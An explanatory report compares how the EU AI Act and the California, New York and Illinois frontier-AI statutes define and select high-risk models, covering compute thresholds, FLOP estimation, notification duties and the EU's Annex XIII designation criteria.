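# How AI statutes define systemic-risk and catastrophic-risk models

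## What these laws have to define

The European Union and three US states have placed duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. These are mostly safety duties, under which a developer must assess whether its model could contribute to a disaster, document how it manages that danger, and report serious incidents to a public authority. The EU's rules form one chapter of the AI Act, a broad regulation published in July 2024. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a narrower statute, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three.

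A fifth text, California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), passed the state legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The law firm Foley attributes the veto to concerns about which models the bill covered. SB 1047 matters because later drafters worked from it. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* describes SB 53, which California did enact, as a pared-down successor to SB 1047 and traces New York's bill to SB 1047 as well.

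All five texts regulate models, the trained systems that underlie chatbots, coding assistants and other products. The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The enacted state laws use "foundation model" for much the same thing, a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Many models fit those descriptions, but legislators wanted to regulate only a few of them.

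### Selecting the model and naming the harm

A definition in such a law can select the models or developers that the law covers, or it can name the harm that a covered developer must assess. For example, a state might regulate every dam more than fifteen meters high and require the owner to study the chance of a flood downstream. The height threshold determines which dams are covered, and "flood" names the harm the owner must assess. A dam above the threshold is still covered even if its owner finds that a flood would hurt nobody.

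The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" both to classify models and to name the danger their providers must assess. Under Article 51, a model becomes a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, with significant effects that can spread at scale. Nobody has to demonstrate a particular danger before a model is classified this way, because the Act treats the risk as coming with the capabilities.

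The state laws define which models and developers they cover separately from the risk those developers must manage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. None of these definitions refers to danger, which is covered by a separate term, "catastrophic risk", that determines what the duties require. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarize its assessments of that risk when it releases a model. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

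No state law has a category of "catastrophic-risk model". A large developer that finds no catastrophic risk in its frontier model must still publish the framework. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a danger from a model below the compute threshold does not qualify, however many people it threatens. New York and Illinois adopted the same approach.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also selected models by compute and training cost rather than by danger, but its harm definition would have had more force. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", so the definition would have limited what a company could release as well as set what its risk assessments had to cover. The first version of New York's law contained a similar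 ban. None of the enacted state laws has one, and their harm definitions mainly govern what developers must assess and disclose.

### Compute, capability and harm

The definitions draw on three elements: compute (how much computation went into a model), capability (what the model can do) and harm (how much damage would meet the definition).

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers that may have fractional parts. The state laws also count integer operations. A machine's speed is measured separately, in operations per second. The statutes use the phrase "quantity of computing power" for the total, though it could be read as speed.

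If eight billion people each did one operation every second, they would need about 400 million years to do 10^26 operations. SB 1047 also regulated large computing clusters, which it defined as linked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days and the AI Act's figure of 10^25 in a little over one day. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

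Engineers can estimate the total from the design of the model. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that it processes in training. The six is made up of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the state line. Halve the data and the figure drops to 6 × 10^25, below the state line and well above the European one. The enacted state laws also add in the compute a developer spends on later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

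A capability element refers to what a model can do, regardless of what it took to build. The plainest example is the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators are to assess with technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks (standardized tests). The state laws make little use of capability to select models, beyond requiring that a foundation model be adaptable to many tasks. They use it later and leave much of its definition to the companies, requiring each large frontier developer to describe its own thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

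A harm element can specify how large the damage must be, how it must come about, or both. SB 53 specifies both. It requires a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and that the model will contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer presents these two requirements as alternatives, which would make the definition far wider than it is. Under the statute, the risk that a model will evade its developer's control counts as catastrophic only if harm on that scale could follow. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no comparable threshold for deaths or property damage.

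### Why drafters began with compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute before the model exists, but can test its capabilities only afterward and count deaths or losses only once they have happened. SB 53 depends on knowing compute in advance, since its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. SB 1047 depended on it more heavily because it required cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol before training began.

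Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable. The relationship is loose, though, which leaves plenty of room for argument about where a statute should set a compute threshold, or whether it should set one at all.

Numerical thresholds also appeal to drafters of laws with penalties because a company can check a number against its own records. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register), which the US president issued in June 2026, instead leaves the Director of the National Security Agency to determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Uncertainty about which models are covered matters less under this order because its framework is voluntary and developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the framework as stopping short of formal licensing.

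Compute is only a proxy for what legislators care about, so a compute threshold can miss models that warrant regulation or cover models that don't. For example, a general model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model under state law even if it turns out to be useless for weapons work, hacking or anything else of concern. The law firm Pillsbury raised this objection to SB 1047, saying the bill applied to all large-scale models regardless of their potential for harm.

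The opposite error is under-inclusion, when a definition leaves out a dangerous model. Suppose another company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (a technique called distillation), and the small model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Its training compute is a hundredth of the state threshold, so the model triggers no obligations for its developer.

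The California Legislature knowingly accepted some under-inclusion in SB 53. In the bill's findings, it lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as one aim, but acknowledges that these companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. New York's legislators first tried to close part of this gap. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, but the amended act has no such clause.

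The EU gives compute a weaker legal role than the state laws do. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can rely on that figure unless the provider shows that its model lacks those capabilities, as the provider of the costly but harmless model above might be able to do. A model trained with less compute still qualifies if evaluation reveals high-impact capabilities or if the Commission finds its capabilities or impact equivalent. The state laws make 10^26 part of the definition, so evidence about a model's capabilities cannot change whether it meets the threshold.

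### Where 10^26 came from

The state threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations comes from the federal *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies on the training, security and testing of very large models. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty was to apply to models trained with more computation than this threshold.

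SB 1047's drafters borrowed the number and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" from the order. They also borrowed much of its description of a large computing cluster, including the network speed of 100 gigabits per second. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, noted this when the bill passed.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. This ended the federal reporting duty. State bills kept the number, and Newsom signed it into California law eight months later. It now applies in the three states only through their own statutes.

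### The five texts and their dates

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has two versions that are easy to mix up. According to the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators passed the first in June 2025, and the governor signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The bill that made those changes, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed the original article, including its definitions, and substituted definitions that follow California's almost word for word.

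Illinois came last, with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* dates the signing to 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the compute and revenue thresholds as "materially identical" to those in the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also uses the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage in its definition of catastrophic risk.

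The AI Act also changed in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps updated, shows that the amending regulation postponed the rules for "high-risk AI systems". Those rules cover particular uses of AI and are separate from the rules on models with systemic risk, which have applied since August 2025.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). As of October 2026, it and the AI Act are therefore the only two of the five that already impose duties on developers.

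| Text | Date | Status in October 2026 | Effective date | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Published 12 July 2024; amended 2026 | In force | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision |
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024; never became law | None | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million |
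| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force | 1 January 2026 | Foundation model above 10^26 operations; further duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 | Foundation model above 10^26 operations; further duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
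| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | Foundation model above 10^26 operations; further duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |

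## EU AI Act: high-impact capabilities and the 10^25 compute presumption

The EU's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines these as models that display "significant generality", perform a wide range of tasks competently, and can be built into many downstream products. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping, before their developers place them on the market.

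Significant generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a rule of thumb. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute, and a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the Act's articles) describes models of at least that size as general. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

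The rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds its compute threshold, but the European Commission wouldn't consider the model general-purpose if it can only transcribe well. The same goes for models that only play chess or forecast the weather. Only general-purpose models can fall into the systemic-risk category, so a narrow model is excluded regardless of its training compute, even at 10^26 FLOP.

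The Act can apply to a model that its developer keeps in-house. The Commission considers such a model to be on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

### A standard that moves with the frontier

Article 51(1)(a) puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines only by comparison with the most advanced models. The definition doesn't list specific abilities or set a minimum test score. A model can therefore stop meeting this definition without changing, because more advanced models have been released.

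The European Commission accepts this consequence. It reads the term as referring to a level of capability that it expects to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". The mention of risks is a little odd, since a test based purely on rank wouldn't depend on them. It may give the Commission some discretion to keep a model in the category because of what the model can do, even after more capable ones have appeared.

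It is also unclear how close to the top a model has to be. On a strict reading, a model slightly weaker than the leaders doesn't qualify because it doesn't match them. The Commission uses a looser test, whether a model is "amongst the most advanced", but gives no cut-off, such as the ten best models or those within some margin of the best score. It also doesn't explain how to treat a model that equals the leaders at programming but trails them at everything else.

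The 10^25 compute threshold doesn't rise automatically as the best models improve. A model above the threshold that is among the best in the world in 2025 but mediocre by 2028 would still be covered by the presumption. Article 52 lets a provider contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, and it lets a provider whose model the Commission has individually designated ask for a reassessment later. It contains no explicit procedure for a model that was classified because of its compute and has since fallen behind. The provider could argue that such a model no longer meets the definition and has dropped out of the category automatically, but it would be risky to stop complying on that basis.

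### The presumption and the duty to notify

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives the legislators' reasons for the 10^25 presumption in Article 51(2). The legislators regarded compute as one relevant approximation of capability when the Act entered into force, and noted that a model's full range of capabilities might become clearer only after release. They called the figure an "initial threshold" and expected benchmarks to supplement it.

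According to the European Commission, a provider's obligations begin as soon as its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), whether the model qualifies through compute or on its capabilities alone. These obligations include evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack. The provider of an openly released model also loses its exemptions from some documentation duties.

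*Article 52* also requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. If the Commission discovers a systemic-risk model that no one has reported, it may designate it as one.

The two-week notification period can begin before training does. Companies plan large training runs and reserve the hardware well ahead, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run (the long initial stage that builds a model's general abilities). A company that expects to exceed 10^25 should notify the Commission at that point. One that expects to stay below should keep track of its compute, in case later work pushes the total over the threshold. In its notification, the company must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how it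 arrived at the figure.

The guidelines also narrow the duty to notify. Article 52(1) applies to any model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which on its face includes a model that has high-impact capabilities but does not exceed the compute threshold. The European Commission considers that, until it adopts further thresholds or benchmarks, the duty arises only when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations or when someone makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

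A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as the best in the world would legally be a systemic-risk model, and its provider would have all the duties that follow. But on the Commission's reading, the provider wouldn't have to report it. A sensible reason for this is that a company can count its own compute much more easily than it can establish where it ranks against competitors. As a result, the Commission may have to find such models itself.

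Since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores the duty up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

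Under Article 52(2), a provider can submit arguments with its notification to keep its model out of the category. The arguments must demonstrate that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, Article 52(3) requires it to reject them, and the model remains in the category.

Article 52(2) is awkwardly drafted. It describes a model that presents no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement", and the requirement is having high-impact capabilities. Read literally, the provision would make a provider concede that its model is among the world's best before arguing that it presents no systemic risks. The European Commission reads the provision more generously and allows a provider to argue that its model lacks those capabilities. It reasons that the Act defines systemic risk as specific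 to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them can't present it.

A provider seeking to rebut the presumption should submit benchmark results or, if the model doesn't exist yet, forecasts of them. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data, training methods, expected use of tools and anything else relevant to its capabilities. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the presumption should be easier to rebut for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations than for one trained with 9 × 10^25.

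The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, which may come months before the model is finished. This timing disadvantages a provider whose planned model would match the leading models at notification but will trail newer ones by the time it is released.

A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but deny that it poses systemic risk, though the European Commission has ruled out relying on safeguards to make that argument. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a filter that blocks such requests wouldn't take it out of the systemic-risk category. This seems right, because otherwise the filter would release the provider from the duty to keep assessing whether the filter works.

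It is hard to see how a provider could still use this route. The guidelines give no example of a characteristic that would make a model with frontier capabilities free of systemic risk, and narrowness can't be one, because a narrow model isn't general-purpose.

Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the provider's obligations. Before rejecting the arguments, the European Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the obligations end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can later designate the model under the separate criteria in Annex XIII.

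### Which computation counts

Under Recital 111, training compute includes computation from all activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and gives examples of compute that does and does not count.

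| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
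| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
| Experiments that help only through what researchers learn from them | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten. The same reasoning seems to cover reinforcement learning in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from only a few.

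Through distillation, a small model can inherit much of its ability from a parent model whose training compute doesn't count toward the small model's total. The rule on synthetic data partly closes this large loophole by counting the compute used to generate text that isn't public. Suppose a developer has a parent model with one trillion parameters generate five trillion tokens of private text, then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating this text takes 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 FLOP. Training the small model adds only 6 × 10^23, which brings the total over the threshold. With a tenth as much text, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^24, well below the threshold. If the same text were already public, the developer wouldn't have to count the compute used to generate it.

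The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so training after release also counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a model is released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then receives two updates of 1.5 × 10^24 each, its total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and its provider has to notify the Commission. A provider might object that recital 111 refers only to computation before deployment, though each update is arguably a new deployment. Compute used to answer users' questions doesn't count because it isn't training, even if a model gives much better answers when it runs longer on each one.

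### Estimating the total

Providers can estimate compute with any method that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30%. The European Commission describes two methods, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware.

The design-based method uses the approximation introduced earlier, six operations per parameter per training token. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

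C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly twice the EU threshold and less than a fifth of the one in the state laws. The model would cross 10^25 after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through training, but its provider knows the planned model size and amount of data, so it has to notify before the run starts. The 30% margin makes no difference here, because even the lowest true value it allows, about 1.3 × 10^25, is above the threshold. The margin matters for estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, where a provider can in good faith report a figure below the threshold while the true total is above it.

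The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice:

C = N × L × H × U.

In one example, the European Commission puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that training achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 42 days to train the 200-billion-parameter model. Operations count equally regardless of numerical precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic doesn't lower a developer's total.

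The factor of six suits dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For example, a model might have a trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them on any given token, and train on 15 trillion tokens. Putting the full trillion into the formula gives 9 × 10^25, far above the threshold. Counting only the operations the model performs gives about 4.5 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. The guidelines' more general formula, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, gives the lower, correct figure.

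### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies adapt models built by others. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. The European Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change.

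For the 200-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train all its parameters on another five trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes it on a billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth as much. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

If a company modifying a model doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold as the cutoff instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it isn't. A company that exceeds the cutoff when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and takes on the full set of duties, because the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.

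The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. For example, training on a billion extra tokens takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore include light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones.

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to what the modification does. A short fine-tuning run may be enough to undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which could greatly change its systemic risk. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat whoever did this as the provider, but the guidelines don't discuss such a case.

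There also seems to be a gap just below the 10^25 threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2.5 × 10^24. The combined total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute. Under the indicative criterion, the second company isn't a provider, and the first never trained a model above the threshold, so neither has to notify.

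### Revising the number

The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Article 51(3) requires it to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds, and adding benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article sets no deadline, and the Commission judges when a change is necessary. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

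Article 51(3) mentions two developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms could be a reason to lower it, and more efficient hardware could be a reason to raise it. Suppose that by 2028 developers can use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to build a model as capable as one that took 10^25 in 2024. A threshold meant to catch that level of capability would have to fall to 2 × 10^24. But more efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, which lets the leading companies train with far more of it. If they were using 10^27 FLOP by then, a threshold meant to single out the most advanced models would have to rise, perhaps to several times 10^26.

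The Act's definition favors raising the compute threshold, since a fixed threshold will cover more and more models that aren't close to the frontier as the frontier advances. Each provider must then notify the Commission and either comply or argue that its model doesn't present systemic risks. Article 52(2) describes success in that argument as exceptional, which would be an odd description if most models just above the threshold could succeed.

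The best reason for leaving the 10^25 threshold unchanged is that a model doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better one. If it could help a novice make a pathogen in 2025, it can still do so in 2028. A counterargument is that by then the better model is the greater worry and defenses may have improved. How convincing this is depends on whether the category is meant to track the frontier, where new dangers are likely to appear first, or to cover every model above some level of danger. Article 3(64) points to the frontier, though many readers would expect the words "systemic risk" to have the broader purpose.

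Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 made 43 sets of changes to the AI Act but did not change Articles 51 and 52, so the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026 still has the original 10^25 threshold. The regulation also restated the Commission's power to revise that threshold. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Until the Commission uses that power, the guidelines let it adjust the category's reach case by case. As frontier models advance, it can accept more arguments against classification from providers whose models are just above 10^25, which would have some of the effect of raising the threshold. Those providers would still have to notify the Commission and comply while they waited for an answer.

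## EU AI Act: Annex XIII and the designation of individual models

The European Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, the Commission must find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, and it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Article 52(4) calls this decision designation and also lets the Commission specify and update the criteria by delegated act.

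The words "or an impact" seem to let the Commission designate a model that is well behind the frontier but very widely used.

Designation also matters more in practice than the Act's wording suggests. Legally, a model with high-impact capabilities is a systemic-risk model regardless of its training compute. But the European Commission states in its FAQ on the Act that it does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or comply with the safety and security obligations unless it has designated their model. This goes further than its 2025 guidelines, which excused such providers only from notifying. The duties for a very capable model below this threshold therefore effectively begin on the day the Commission designates it.

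### How a designation starts

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms and can't have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence.

An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are full. It goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel provides that information. If the office decides to act, it informs a board of member-state representatives and can then demand documents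 from the provider, evaluate the model or request safety measures. Otherwise it closes the alert. The two-week limit applies only to this first decision, and there is no deadline for designating the model.

The panel may struggle to gather evidence about a model whose developer publishes little. The expert leading a task can ask the AI Office to formally request documents, but only with the backing of a third of the panel's members, and the office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. The panel may therefore need the office's help to gather evidence for the case it wants to submit to the office.

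Under Article 90(1), the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the criteria for classification. The European Commission's *Recital 163* page also sets out these two grounds. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts on the first ground, although the second is the one written for classification. This looks like a drafting slip, but it should make little difference, because the Commission can treat any alert as information and then act on its own initiative.

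### Reassessment and the public list

A provider can request reassessment six months after a designation, and again six months after any decision to maintain it. Article 52(5) requires the request to give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess the designation.

A provider that believes the Commission was wrong from the start has no new reasons to offer and would have to challenge the designation in the EU courts. A provider whose model has since fallen behind the frontier has a better argument, at least if the Commission designated the model for its capabilities. If the designation was based on the number of users, the provider would presumably have to show that many had left.

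Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of all systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list is meant to include both designated models and those classified through compute.

### The seven criteria

Annex XIII mixes measures of a model's size, capability and reach. Only one of its criteria comes with a number.

| Criterion | What it measures | How the Commission could measure it | Cut-off in the annex |
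|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Size | Count from the model's design | None |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Size, and indirectly capability | Tokens for size; no standard unit for quality | None |
| (c) Training compute | Size | FLOP, or estimates based on cost, time or energy | None |
| (d) Input and output modalities | Capability | Types of data handled, compared with the best models for each type | Mentions state-of-the-art thresholds but sets none |
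| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and tools | Capability | Test scores and trials of multi-step tasks | None |
| (f) Impact on the internal market due to reach | Reach | Business accounts in the Union | Presumed at 10,000 registered business users |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Reach | User accounts | None |

**Parameters** are easy to count but are a weak indicator of capability. In a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren ran four benchmarks on 33 models. A Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters got a higher overall score than a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion. The annex also doesn't specify whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only those it uses on each token, and the two counts can differ by a factor of 20.

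**Training data** is easier to measure by size than by quality, though even token counts aren't perfectly comparable, since developers split text into tokens differently. Quality may matter more, and Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that it can greatly affect capability without showing up in training compute. A developer that filters its data carefully could build a better model with less data, but the annex provides no way to score data quality.

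**Compute** largely repeats the information in the previous two criteria. For a dense model, any two of parameters, training tokens and compute give the third, so the Commission would count size more than once if it treated them as independent evidence. Compute will usually weigh against designation, since the models that need designating are mostly below 10^25. The option to estimate it from cost, time or energy helps when the Commission lacks the developer's records, though a run of the same size costs less as chips improve.

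**Modalities** are the types of data a model accepts and produces, such as text, images or sound. The annex lists biological sequences as an example, which is the closest any of the seven criteria comes to naming a particular danger. A model that handles only protein sequences is probably too narrow for the Commission to designate, so the example is more relevant to a general model that can also work with genetic data.

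**Benchmarks and evaluations**, listed in criterion (e), are the most direct evidence of capability. The criterion covers how many tasks the model can do without additional training and how well it can learn new ones. It also covers the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use, which makes it the main way to take account of AI agents, systems that carry out actions such as running code or searching the web.

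The European Commission doesn't treat agents as a separate legal category. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission also says a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designation, but describes its views on agents as preliminary.

A model's abilities depend partly on the software tools it can use, which complicates a law that classifies models. A model that fails a programming task in a chat window might complete it with a code editor and several hours to work. If a customer built those tools, the model's provider could face designation partly because of the customer's work. Testing models with commonly available tools would be sensible, but the annex does not specify which tools count.

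**Market reach** is the only criterion in the annex with a numerical presumption. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Unlike the 10^25 presumption, this one satisfies a single criterion and doesn't classify the model by itself. The wording refers to availability, so a model in a cloud company's catalog could arguably meet the threshold if the company had 10,000 European business customers, even if only a few hundred used the model.

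The number of registered end-users would reflect the reach of a consumer chatbot, but the annex gives no threshold and doesn't limit the count to people in the EU. The count also excludes anyone who uses a service without an account. An openly released model that people run on their own computers could have a large audience and no registered users.

### How the criteria fit together

The Commission must take all seven criteria into account, and recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". The annex does not weight the criteria or set a minimum number that a model must satisfy. None of the criteria measures how many people the model could injure or how much damage it could do.

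Two officials could apply Annex XIII carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same model. For example, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens would use about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, less than a fifth of the EU threshold. It might nearly match the best models as a programming agent, trail them at most other tasks, and have 12,000 business users in the Union. Its size would weigh against designation, its number of business users would weigh in favor, and its benchmark results could weigh either way, depending on how much the Commission cares about programming.

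### Turning benchmarks into a score

The Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts in October 2025 to help the Commission apply these rules. The studies don't represent the Commission's position. The study on high-impact capabilities shows how a regulator might express a model's abilities as a number instead of relying on a general impression.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a basket of six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, difficult science questions, mathematics, programming and longer tasks for agents. Their worked example uses four of them. They first put the scores on a common scale, then apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. They interpret this combination as general capability. It accounted for 69% of the variation in their sample, and the resulting formula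 is

Score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25.

K is the model's score on MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), S on GPQA-diamond (science), M on MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and P on HumanEval (programming), each as a fraction between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which gives about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The paper uses this as an illustrative cut-off and leaves the real choice to the regulator. To save money, it suggests testing models in stages and stopping if one does poorly. For example, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro wouldn't need further tests.

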